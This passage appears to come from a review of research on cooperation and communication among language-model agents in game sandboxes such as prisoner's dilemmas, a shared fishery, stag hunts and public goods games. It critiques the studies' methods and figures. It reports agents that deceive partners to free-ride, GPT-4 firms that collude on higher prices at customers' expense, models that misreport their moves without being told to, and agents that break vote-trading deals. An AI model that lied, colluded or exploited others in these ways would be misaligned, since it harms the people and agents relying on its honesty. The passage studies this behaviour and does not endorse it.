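| A and B, silence and reworded silence | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |

### The same game in different units

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, carried out this kind of analysis on real models. They used the original prisoner's dilemma story, in which two suspects each want a low penalty. If both cooperate with each other, each gets a penalty of 2, and if both defect, each gets 6. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten constants, from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory this makes no difference, because it only changes the units. They also wrote the prompt in five languages. Five models each played copies of themselves in 2,000 games of ten rounds.

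The cooperation rates varied across the 250 combinations of model, language and scale, and the researchers divided the variance as follows.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Model and scale together | 17.9% |
| Model and language together | 17.0% |
| Scale | 5.8% |
| Language and scale together | 3.6% |
| Language | 1.5% |
| Remainder | 8.7% |

The interaction between scale and model is three times as large as the effect of scale itself, and even that smaller effect depends on one model, Grok 4.20. Grok cooperated 27% of the time at the smallest scale, less than any other model, and 91% of the time when the original penalties were doubled, more than any other. Without Grok, scale accounts for 0.9% of the variance, which is indistinguishable from chance. Each of the other four models still responds to scale in its own way, but the models' responses partly cancel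 out when averaged over all five.

The largest single share supports the model-first view, and most of the rest supports the interaction view, because the two interactions that involve the model add up to 35%. Rules account for a small share, but Han and colleagues chose changes that a purely rational player would ignore, and did not add a channel, a punishment or a contract.

The language figures also need some caution, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the numbers as penalties but then tell the agent to maximize its reward. Some of the interaction between model and language may therefore reflect how each model deals with this contradiction.

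The analysis also averages over another part of the prompt that had large effects, so the table doesn't show them. Each agent's prompt included one extra sentence, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen3 cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the story doesn't make clear whether a cooperative suspect helps the partner or the police. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 21 percentage points more when told it was cooperative at the eight larger scales, but less at the two smallest.

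The benchmark of Tewolde and colleagues has the opposite balance, with very different rules and fairly similar models. For the prisoner's dilemma, they list each model's average earnings under six sets of rules. The same kind of calculation on those figures attributes about 74% of the variance to the rules, under 5% to the models and the remaining fifth or so to interaction and noise. Earnings are not cooperation rates, since a model can also earn more by exploiting others. Even so, the contrast with the payoff-scaling study fits the made-up example. In both studies, the interaction accounts for more of the variance than the smaller main effect.

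A smaller experiment, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), varies whether players keep the same partner for 100 rounds. In the human data it uses, cooperation falls from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both conditions, while Microsoft's Phi rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones. The evidence is weak because the models were small and the condition with changing partners also removed the opponent's memory. Still, it is hard to describe these results as a single effect of changing partners.

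### Do recent models cooperate or defect?

Two of these studies appear to contradict each other, but their experiments differ in at least four ways. Tewolde and colleagues report that recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always defect in one-shot dilemmas. Affonso reports that these two models cooperate 69.0% and 56.8% of the time, respectively.

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Affonso |
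|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One | Usually ten, announced in advance |
| Goal in the prompt | Maximize your own points | None in the published template |
| Basic prisoner's dilemma payoffs | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5's opponents | Language models | Fixed strategies |

The number of rounds probably matters most. When Tewolde and colleagues let the same pair play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, still under the instruction to maximize points, the average score rose from 1.10 to 1.77. Mutual defection gives 1 point and mutual cooperation gives 2. So the same models can look like defectors or cooperators within a single study.

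Affonso's announced tenth round provides a further check because, as in a one-shot game, no later rounds follow, although the players have already played nine. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 dropped from 47.1% to 1.5%. For these two models the contradiction more or less disappears, since they too defect once nobody can retaliate.

Cooperation by Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9% to 32.2%, while cooperation by Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, from 55.6% to 56.9%. Affonso suggests that Opus may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but allows that it may simply not apply end-of-game reasoning to such decisions. Either way, model and rule interact, because the same known ending stops some models from cooperating and has no visible effect on another.

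That leaves Sonnet 4.5, which cooperated in about a third of last rounds in one study and almost never in the one-shot games of the other. The instruction to maximize its own points may explain the difference, since a model with no stated goal may give some weight to fairness. The payoffs and the mix of games could also contribute. Affonso had planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale. Testing Sonnet 4.5 in one-round and ten-round games, each with and without the instruction, would answer most of the question.

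A cooperation rate near 50% can also come from random choice rather than a preference for cooperating. Unlike the other models, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the one-shot games. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where it identified the better move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

### Experiments that would separate the three views

Deciding between the views requires an experiment that tests many models, each under the same many sets of rules, with the rules chosen from the options that real designers have. All models would have to face the same opponents, since otherwise a model's score would partly depend on which opponents it met, and the prompts would have to state the same goal.

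Prediction is a better test, since the shares of variance depend on which models and rules are selected. A researcher could set aside some combinations of model and rules and try to predict their cooperation rates from the rest. If the average for each set of rules predicts these rates well, whichever model is playing, the rules-first view is right for that range of conditions. If each model's average predicts them well under any of the rules, the model-first view is right for that range. If the two averages combined still predict poorly, as they would for A and B, the researcher has to test the particular model under the particular rules.

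Distinguishing a rate of 90% from one of 85% by two standard errors takes about 350 independent games for each combination of model and rules, and rounds within a game are not independent. The cost would still be modest. Affonso spent $1,950 on 51,906 trials, or just under four cents each. At that price, running 350 games for each combination of 20 models and ten sets of rules would cost about $2,600, or more if most of the models were expensive.

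## Does a free message channel raise cooperation?

Talking raised cooperation among people even in games where, under standard theory, it should have no effect. Language models may not share the human habit of keeping promises, so it helps to start with how free messages should affect agents that care only about their own points.

Farrell and Rabin's reasoning implies that messages should raise cooperation in a stag hunt, where an agent does best to keep a promise that the others believe, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where it does best to break that promise. Most sandboxes fall between these two cases because the agents play the same dilemma many times.

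### What repetition changes

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, another round follows with probability 0.8. Suppose each agent chooses at the start either to cooperate until its partner defects and then defect for good, or to always defect. The row player's expected points are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 10 | 4 |
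| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

A player does best by following the same plan as their partner. This makes the choice between plans a stag hunt, even though each round is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise is worth keeping if the partner believes it.

A promise to cooperate still doesn't prove that an agent will cooperate. An agent that intends to defect forever would make the same promise, because it earns 7 if its partner trusts it and 5 otherwise. But the lie helps it only once, because the partner sees the defection and stops cooperating. This protection works only if agents can see who broke a promise and can stop cooperating with that agent without hurting everyone else. A two-player game meets both conditions, but a game with a shared pot or lake fails the second, even when all moves are public.

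### Five fishers who talk after the catch

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of communication by removing it from GovSim, their shared-resource simulation. Each month in the fishery scenario has four steps.

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and the simulation carries out all five decisions at once.
2. Everyone learns what each agent caught.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like in ordinary language.
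4. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, it collapses and the fishing is over.

A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute, use the same arithmetic.

Even with discussion, eight of the 13 models in the main table never kept a resource going for 12 months, and GPT-4 did so in only one of 15 runs. GPT-4o succeeded in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40% and Qwen-110B in 20%. Piatti and colleagues tested only these last four models without discussion.

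When the agents could not talk, their overuse, meaning the share of catches above the sustainable level, rose by 22% (21% according to the paper's introduction). It is unclear whether this rise is relative or in percentage points. The four models' overuse with talk averages about 24%, so overuse without talk would be about 29% if the rise is relative and 46% if it is in percentage points.

On either reading, the estimate applies to models that had already managed the resource when they could talk. Talk also had less chance to help the weaker models, because the first catch comes before the first discussion. If five agents take 20 tons each, they empty the lake before any of them has sent a message.

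It is also unclear whether discussion helped by building trust or by spreading knowledge of how much agents could sustainably harvest. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify the messages, and it labeled 54% of them as negotiation (the introduction gives 62%), 45% as information and 1% as excuses or punishment. In most conversations the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Yet when models had to choose a harvest on their own, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Many agents may therefore have needed to learn the sustainable amount more than they needed a commitment from others. Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the level of harvesting above which the stock would shrink. This lengthened survival by four months on average, with no change to the agents' goals.

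*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) repeated the fishery with eight of the original models, running each three times. Each model passed or failed as it had in the original study. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted 12 months in every run, while the other six collapsed within two months. The reproduction did not include the silent version, so the 22% figure still comes only from the original runs.

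Their mixed groups show more closely how talk changes behavior. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. When a single GPT-4o-mini joined four copies of DeepSeek-V3, it overfished at first but reduced its catch after the others proposed a sustainable limit. In a published conversation, it admitted to catching 20 tons and agreed to take 10 from then on if everyone else did. These groups lasted the full 12 months. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini and three of DeepSeek-V3, the GPT-4o-mini agents also cut back after talking, but the three runs lasted 3, 4 and 12 months.

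An agreement to take 10 tons each can come too late, because that catch is sustainable only when the lake is full. If three agents take 10 tons in the first month and two take 20, 30 tons remain and grow to 60. If everyone then takes 10, the stock falls to 10 tons, grows back to 20, and is gone after the next catch. To sustain the stock after that first month, the group would have had to agree on six tons each.

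These mixed groups had no silent counterpart either. Because all catches were public, GPT-4o-mini might have copied its neighbors without any discussion.

### One word before the hunt

Communication should raise cooperation most easily in a stag hunt. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a four-agent version in which each agent broadcasts a single word before choosing its move. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get nothing, while each hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do.

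Messages are more credible here than in Farrell and Rabin's example because a hare has a fixed value. An agent that plans to hunt hare gains nothing by luring the others after the stag, so it has no reason to lie. The remaining difficulty is trusting three others at once. Hunting stag has a higher expected reward only if the probability that all three others do the same is above 30%. If they decide independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must do so with a probability of more than about 67%.

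In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, groups made up of a Mixtral, a Qwen, a Llama and a DeepSeek model never chose stag without communication. With the one-word channel, they chose it 48.3% of the time according to one version of the paper and 96.7% according to another. The payoffs suggest that the version with the lower figure reports cooperation rates at half their true value. For groups made of two pairs of related models, that version gives a cooperation rate of 50.0% with the channel, but also a payoff of 30.0 points with no variation, which it describes as perfect coordination. The game lasted three rounds, so 30 points each means that all four agents chose stag every time, a rate of 100%.

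The most likely explanation is that the lower figures count the agents' words as well as their moves in the total. In a round with talk, each agent produces one word and one move, so 58 stag choices are 96.7% of the 60 moves but only 48.3% of the 120 words and moves. If so, one word from each agent took the mixed groups from complete failure to almost complete success. It also raised the related pairs' rate of stag choices from 52.2% to 100%, whereas the lower figures seem to show a slight fall.

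In cooperative rounds, 73% of the agents' messages were "stag". According to Madmoun and Lahlou, words such as "together" and "cooperate" were less effective because they did not name a move.

The same channel was less clearly helpful in a four-agent public goods game with punishment and a multiplier of 1.6. Contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that agents who signaled goodwill became targets for exploitation and punishment.

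The fall in payoffs may reflect fewer rounds rather than lower earnings per round. In another version of the game, with a multiplier of 4.0, talk brought contributions to 100% and payoffs to exactly 480 tokens. With full contributions, each agent would earn 800 tokens over ten rounds and 480 over six. So either punishment destroyed exactly 320 tokens per agent in groups where everyone contributed, or the groups that talked played fewer rounds. If they played six rounds and the silent groups played ten, payoffs at the lower multiplier rose with talk, from about 18 to about 21 tokens a round.

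The game with the higher multiplier is also no longer a dilemma. The pot is multiplied by four and split among four players, so each player gets back every token it contributes. Groups of OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, went from 0% to 100% cooperation in this game when they could talk. The change is large, but it shows agents agreeing to contribute when doing so loses them no tokens.

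### Repairing trust between two agents

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compares open and silent versions of two real dilemmas. All its agents run on Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, and each has one of three hidden personas. A neutral agent tries to maximize its payoff, a benevolent one avoids deceiving or taking advantage of others, and a deceptive one is told to mislead others for its own benefit.

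In the first game, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds, though the prompt tells them only that each round has a 70% chance of leading to another. The software reverses each move with a probability of 10%, so an agent that sees a defection can't tell whether its partner meant it. Both moves come out as intended in only 81% of rounds. If both agents cooperated until the first defection and always defected afterwards, an accident would end their cooperation after about five rounds on average.

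Messages can help here by letting agents distinguish accidental defections from betrayals. Each agent writes one sentence after choosing its move, and its partner reads it in the next round, so a message can explain the last move as well as announce the next one. After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.22 when they could send messages, compared with 0.09 when they could not. In one game without messages, two neutral agents each kept defecting just as the other tried to restore cooperation, until both gave up. In a game with messages, one agent explained a defection and said it hoped to cooperate again, and both cooperated in the next round.

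This trust was justified when the messages came from honest agents. Neutral agents broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate, and benevolent agents broke none. For both, knowing the message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next move by about half a bit (one bit would fully settle a choice between two equally likely moves). Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises, and their messages reduced uncertainty by only 0.02 bits.

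Lying gave only a brief advantage in this game, because the partner could respond by defecting. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the measured payoffs to model a population in which types with above-average payoffs become more common. When agents could talk, the deceptive type died out, and a population of benevolent agents was stable in 70% of the resampled data sets. Without messages, a deceptive population was stable in 26% of them. The prompt assigned the personas, so the results are only weak evidence of how often a model would choose to lie without such an instruction.

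Agents can also use communication to cooperate at others' expense. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) had two GPT-4 agents run competing firms and set prices each round. The competitive price was 6, and the price that would maximize the firms' joint profit was 8. Firms that couldn't communicate settled near 7, while those that could began making explicit price agreements within the first 30 rounds and ended near 8.

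When Wu and colleagues let a pair of firms talk for 400 rounds and then blocked communication for another 200, prices settled between 7 and 8. Some of the price rise therefore depended on continued conversation. For the firms, talking solved a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the result would count as a success on a cooperation score, even though their customers paid higher prices.

### A liar in a group

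Tirapongprasert and colleagues' second game removes the partner's best defense against a liar. Four agents share an orchard that fills with waste. In each round, every agent chooses to harvest or clean. Harvesters split the apples equally, and cleaners earn nothing. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners are enough to keep it steady. If too much waste builds up, the orchard yields fewer apples.

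The table shows average payoffs per round when one agent differs from the other three.

| Group | Lone agent, silent | Lone agent, talk | Each other agent, silent | Each other agent, talk | Group total, silent | Group total, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 | 10.18 | 11.27 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 | 10.01 | 11.50 |
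| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 | 9.19 | 8.67 |
| 1 benevolent, 3 neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.07 | 9.38 | 8.38 |

A message channel nearly doubled the earnings of one deceiver playing with three benevolent agents and cut each benevolent agent's income by about a third. The deceiver promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The benevolent agents cleaned more often than they had without messages, and the deceiver collected much of the extra fruit.

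Three of the four agents were worse off, even though the honest agents cleaned more and the group as a whole earned more. A researcher who looked only at common measures of cooperation, such as the honest agents' cleaning rate or the group's total earnings, would report that talk had helped.

The neutral newcomer cared only about its own payoff but almost never lied about its moves. In silence it earned more than twice as much as its benevolent companions, but with talk it earned less than they did. So talk favored deception, not self-interest alone. Honest groups earned less in total when they could talk, because they coordinated on too much cleaning and left apples unpicked.

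Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the deceiver's success to the nature of the shared resource. A victim in the two-player game can stop cooperating with the liar, but an agent in the orchard that stops cleaning hurts everyone, and nobody can keep a free rider away from the apples. This argument agrees with the theory, but the games also differ in payoffs, number of players and whether messages are private or public, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

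### Teams with no reason to defect

Talk should be most useful when agents want the same thing and only need to agree on who does what. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ALEM, a benchmark much richer than a stag hunt. Three agents explore, craft tools, trade and fight in a large survival game. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same object in the same step, and others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a short time.

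Tessera and colleagues tested two models on the hardest setting, removing one component of the harness at a time. Scores are percentages of the maximum reward, given separately for tasks that need coordination and for ordinary tasks.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | Gemma 4 31B, coordination | Gemma 4 31B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
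| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning reduced or off | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Removing messages cut the coordination score by more than half for both models, a larger drop than either of the other changes caused. Performance on ordinary tasks suffered much less, and Gemma's score even rose slightly, so the lack of messages probably did not simply confuse the agents. The content of the messages also suggests that the agents used them to coordinate. Across the three difficulty levels, 41% of Gemini's messages assigned an action to a teammate and 36% dealt with timing, compared with 31% and 22% of Gemma's.

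These scores measure coordination, and few of the tasks give an agent a reason to betray another. Some of the tasks that need simultaneous action give no reward to an agent working alone. Others resemble a stag hunt, in which an agent can get a small, safe reward alone or a larger one by working with others. A channel that more than doubles success on such tasks might not raise cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

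Even when agents share an interest, talk may make little difference. Wu and colleagues also simulated 100 agents escaping from a room with three exits, where nearby agents could tell one another about crowding. At round 15, the groups that couldn't talk were slightly ahead. After 30 rounds, an average of 92 agents had escaped with talk and 88 without, and by round 50 the averages were 100.0 and 99.8. Wu and colleagues describe this as strong evidence for communication, but a gap this small is weak evidence with only five runs per condition. The prompts already gave every agent its distance from each exit and the level of crowding there, so the messages provided little new information.

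In other teams, the agents fail to take responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the finished program catches.

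In the basic setup, the manager hands out subtasks and nobody can send messages. With Claude Mythos Preview, these teams scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent doing the whole job. With Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the gap was about 35 points. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. The figures below show the estimated gain from each over the basic team, across five models.

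| Change | Gain in safety score |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole system | 26.4 points |
| A safety lead and a written safety specification | 31.8 points |

The gain from group chat is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Chat partly closed the gap for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but it did not do so reliably for the other models or in a second task where the team built a news recommender.

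Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and when they found a problem, they often treated it as outside their subtask. Chat lets agents report problems, but it doesn't assign anyone to fix them. None of these agents could gain by defecting, so the safety score is not a cooperation rate. A researcher who saw only the final program might still mistake this kind of failure for a lack of cooperation.

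### When talk helps and what remains open

Free messages are most useful when agents are willing to cooperate but lack information that a teammate can supply, such as which move it will make, when it will act or whether its last defection was an accident. A channel adds little when agents already have that information or when no agent is responsible for acting on it. It helps exploiters when they can persuade others to contribute by lying and the others can't exclude them from the benefit.

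Theory's sharpest prediction is about the prisoner's dilemma played once. None of the experiments above tests it, because all their dilemmas are repeated. A direct test would pair agents that never meet again, tell them to maximize their own points, and compare cooperation with no messages to cooperation after one exchange of messages. If messages raised cooperation, the models would be keeping promises even though breaking them would earn more points, as many people do. With about 30 independent games in each condition, counting one agent's move per game, a rise from 10% to 30% would equal two standard errors.

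It is unclear whether discussion helps in GovSim by building trust or by helping agents calculate the sustainable limit. An experimenter could run four versions, with and without discussion and with and without a stated limit, and hold the first discussion before the first catch. If discussion still helps when every agent knows the limit, the agents are using it to reassure one another; otherwise, it mainly helped them with the calculation. The experiment should also include weaker models, which the original test left out.

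The orchard needs a version with the same four agents, payoffs and public messages, but in which the group can deny apples to one member. If deceivers then lose their advantage, Tirapongprasert and colleagues' explanation is correct. If deceivers keep it, the honest agents are failing to recognize the lies or to act on them, even though every harvest is on record.

All of these tests should include a third condition besides talk and silence, in which the channel is open but the experimenter replaces each message with one from an unrelated game. This is because opening a channel also changes the prompt. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' silent games, for instance, the prompt told agents that they could not communicate with their opponent in any way, which may itself make a model more suspicious. If irrelevant messages raised cooperation as much as real ones, the increase would not be due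 to what the agents said to each other.

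## Who hears a message, when it is sent and whether sending is a choice

Besides opening or closing a channel, the designer of a sandbox chooses who reads a message, whether it arrives before the moves it might influence, whether it arrives as written, what the sender gives up to send it, and whether an agent has to write one. Two studies of "communication" can differ on all of these choices.

### One reader or four

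Seyedin and colleagues call their five-agent public goods game the Hierarchical Game, because later versions add a manager. In the version without a manager, they tested copies of the same model in four setups, which let each agent send a public message to all four others, a private message to one of them, both, or neither before contributing. The table gives the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything, with the average contribution out of 20 tokens in brackets.

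| Model | Silence | Private only | Public only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 0% (0.0) | 15.5% (1.2) | 55.5% (5.25) | 62% (5.7) |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% (0.4) | 77.5% (12.2) | 95% (19.0) | 95% (19.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% (5.6) | 31.5% (3.3) | 99.5% (15.0) | 93% (18.5) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% (9.7) | 98% (13.5) | 100% (15.1) | 100% (15.1) |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (12.4) | 100% (10.0) |
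| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (16.6) | 100% (20.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| Average | 59% (5.9) | 70% (9.5) | 92% (14.5) | 92% (14.7) |

Public messages raised the average cooperation rate by 33 points and private messages by 11, though Gemini cooperated less with private messages than with none. Seyedin and colleagues think that private messages led to side deals nobody could enforce, while public ones created norms that agents then followed.

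A public message also reaches more agents than a private one. If each of the five agents writes once, public messages are read 20 times in total and private messages five times. An agent in this game needs at least three other contributors to come out ahead, but it learns about only one other agent's plans from a private promise. A fairer comparison would let each agent send the same private message to all four others. The channels would then differ only in that agents know everyone has read a public message.

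Grok's cooperation rate rose by 73 points when private messages were the only kind allowed, which is hard to explain by anything the agents wrote. Across all the experiments, Grok sent 1.0 private messages per 100 decisions, against 43.2 for Claude. GPT-4o sent 435 private messages at a rate of 17.7 per 100 decisions, which implies about 2,500 decisions. If Grok made a similar number, it wrote roughly 25 private messages in the whole study. The wording of the prompt may have mattered more. In the silent condition, agents are told that they cannot communicate and should decide "based on the game state only".

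Chance is another possible explanation, because the silent results don't replicate within the study. The two matching sets of silent runs differ for DeepSeek (64% against 97%) and Grok (16% against 4.5%) as well as Gemini (96% against 55.5%). These differences largely cancel out in the six-model average, which is 63% in one set and 59% in the other, but they matter a great deal for a single model. With 96% as the baseline, public talk barely changed Gemini's result, and private talk lowered it by 64.5 points. With 55.5% as the baseline, private talk lowered it by only 24.

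The number of trials probably explains much of this. The main text reports five per condition, but an appendix gives a range of two to five, and the figures in the table fit two. Two trials of 20 rounds with five agents make 200 decisions, and every rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of decisions out of 200. Five trials would make 500 decisions, and 55.5% of 500 is not a whole number. With two groups per condition, one group that stops contributing can move the rate by up to 50 percentage points.

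The evidence that public messages increase contributions more than private ones is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the silent runs. All six models contributed more tokens with only public messages than with only private messages. If audience made no difference, all six would do so by chance about one time in 64.

### Adding a manager, then paying one

In the next experiments, one agent serves as manager and can spend up to ten tokens a round on fines and up to ten on rewards. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100% under a manager and Qwen's from 0% to between 56% and 76%, and they attribute the increases to enforcement. But the groups with a manager could also talk, and the comparison groups could not. With both kinds of message and no manager, Grok cooperated 95% of the time and Qwen 62%. Compared with those rates, Grok's rate under a manager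 was five percentage points higher, and Qwen's was between 6 points lower and 14 points higher.

Groups that mix five of the six models allow a cleaner test because talk stays open throughout. With an elected manager, all six mixes cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, the mix that left out Qwen stayed at 99.5%, and the five that included it fell to between 80.5% and 90%. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector but not two. Cooperation did stay at 99.5% when four Claude agents were grouped with one Qwen. But it fell to 85.5% in the mix without Grok, where Qwen was also the only habitual defector, so cooperation seems to depend on who the peers are as well as how many of them defect.

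In six pairings, one model managed four workers running another model, and no manager spent any tokens on fines or rewards. Qwen workers still cooperated 91% to 95% of the time. Claude workers gave 10 tokens under a Qwen manager and 19.9 under a Grok manager. Actual punishment did not cause this difference, which may have come from messages, example or the unspoken threat of a fine.

The salary experiment shows that the use of a private channel depends on what there is to trade. Managers stood for election every five rounds, and candidates could write privately to voters. The table shows the number of offers to trade votes for favors per 100 decisions, before and after managers began receiving five extra tokens a round.

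| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The salary led four models to start making deals or, in Qwen's case, to make more than twice as many. Claude had already been bargaining without it. When the job cost three tokens instead, deals became rarer. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to the end, the parties kept 18%, voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. The study's deception rate doesn't include any of these deals, because it compares contributions only with what agents announced in public.

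Experiments can also vary who learns about a punishment. When everyone saw whom the manager had fined and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their public promises. When fines were anonymous, they broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% respectively. Qwen broke about 21% in both conditions. The differences for the first three models are only a few percentage points, and Seyedin and colleagues advise caution about differences that small.

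Elections rarely replaced a manager. This happened in none of the 27 elections in same-model groups and 4 of the 48 in mixed groups. Telling agents that the other players were human, or revealing which models they were, also made little difference. However, baseline cooperation again differed between experiments. Qwen cooperated between 88.5% and 96.5% of the time in the experiment on beliefs, but no more than 76% under an elected manager in the earlier one, although the only stated difference is a sentence about who the other players are.

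### Before or after the other player's move

A lie can benefit the sender only if the recipient gets it before acting. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested whether models are sensitive to this timing. The models played Matching Pennies, a purely competitive game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose A or B and then wrote a message to its opponent. In one condition the opponent had not yet chosen. In the other it already had, so the message could not affect the outcome. Each of 18 models played 144 trials per condition without being instructed to deceive.

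Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice significantly more often when the message could still influence the opponent. For nine of them the p-value was below 0.001, which would remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The highest rate of misreporting was around 50%, which is also the best rate in theory, since a listener learns nothing from a message that is false half the time. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" reduced misreporting in eight models.

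Cooperation is impossible in Matching Pennies, so the result is about honesty. But the same models also played a stag hunt, where Taylor and Bergen counted 244 trials in which a model announced the risky joint option and took the safe one, and 66 in which it did the reverse. Aumann's objection to cheap talk would predict this pattern. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025. Those with better scores on reasoning tests tended to adjust their honesty more to the situation, so newer models may adjust theirs even more.

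The sandboxes in the previous section collect messages at different times. Seyedin and colleagues collect them before contributions, when a false promise can still persuade others to contribute tokens. Tirapongprasert and colleagues collect them after the move, so a message can mislead others about future rounds but not about the current one. Honesty rates from the two designs are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. Delivery time can also affect cooperation. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* reports that mutual cooperation first fell as delays grew and then recovered.

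*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents develop industry and armies, draw on a shared biosphere and can attack their neighbors. Letting agents declare future attacks lowered the risk of extinction but did not suppress conflict, so whether declarations appear to improve cooperation depends on whether it is measured by survival or by attacks. Some agents lied in their declarations without being given permission to lie, and explicit permission mostly added bluffs and diversions.

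### Messages that arrive altered

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, studied what happens when reports are unreliable. Five copies of a model play a stag hunt that needs at least three stag hunters to succeed. A successful stag hunter gets 4 points, an unsuccessful one gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 2. The agents move in turn, and each reads the earlier agents' reports, which consist of a move, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. For some agents, the software reverses the move and asks the model to write a reason that fits the reversed one, without any agent learning that this is happening.

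| Agents with reversed moves | Hunts that would have succeeded on the original choices | Hunts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse in the last column comes from the software reversing the agents' choices, not from a breakdown of trust. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses three of those choices, two hunters remain and the hunt fails, however much the agents trust one another. Liu and colleagues also make this point. The agents' own choices worsened far less.

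The design cannot separate the effect of a false message from the effect of a changed move, because the software alters both together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a version that corrupts the transcript and leaves the moves alone. A more basic problem is that the report later agents read is accurate, since the reversed move is the one that counts. An agent is right to believe a report of "hare", and to that agent the corrupted agents are simply players who hunt hare. The experiment is therefore closer to one with unreliable teammates than to one with unreliable messages.

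The study also had no five-agent group without corruption for comparison, and agents were prompted to help the group reach the best outcome rather than maximize their own points. Within those limits, agents clearly responded to what they read. They were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all visible reports were of stag than when none were.

### Harnesses that demand a message

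Most sandboxes don't let an agent stay silent. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the harness prompts both players for a message every round, holds the first until the second is ready, and reveals them together before either player moves. Madmoun and Lahlou require one word from each of their four hunters, then tell every agent to analyze the words and ask itself, among other things, "Is it a trick?" A harness like this guarantees that agents send messages and think about them, which an open channel alone does not.

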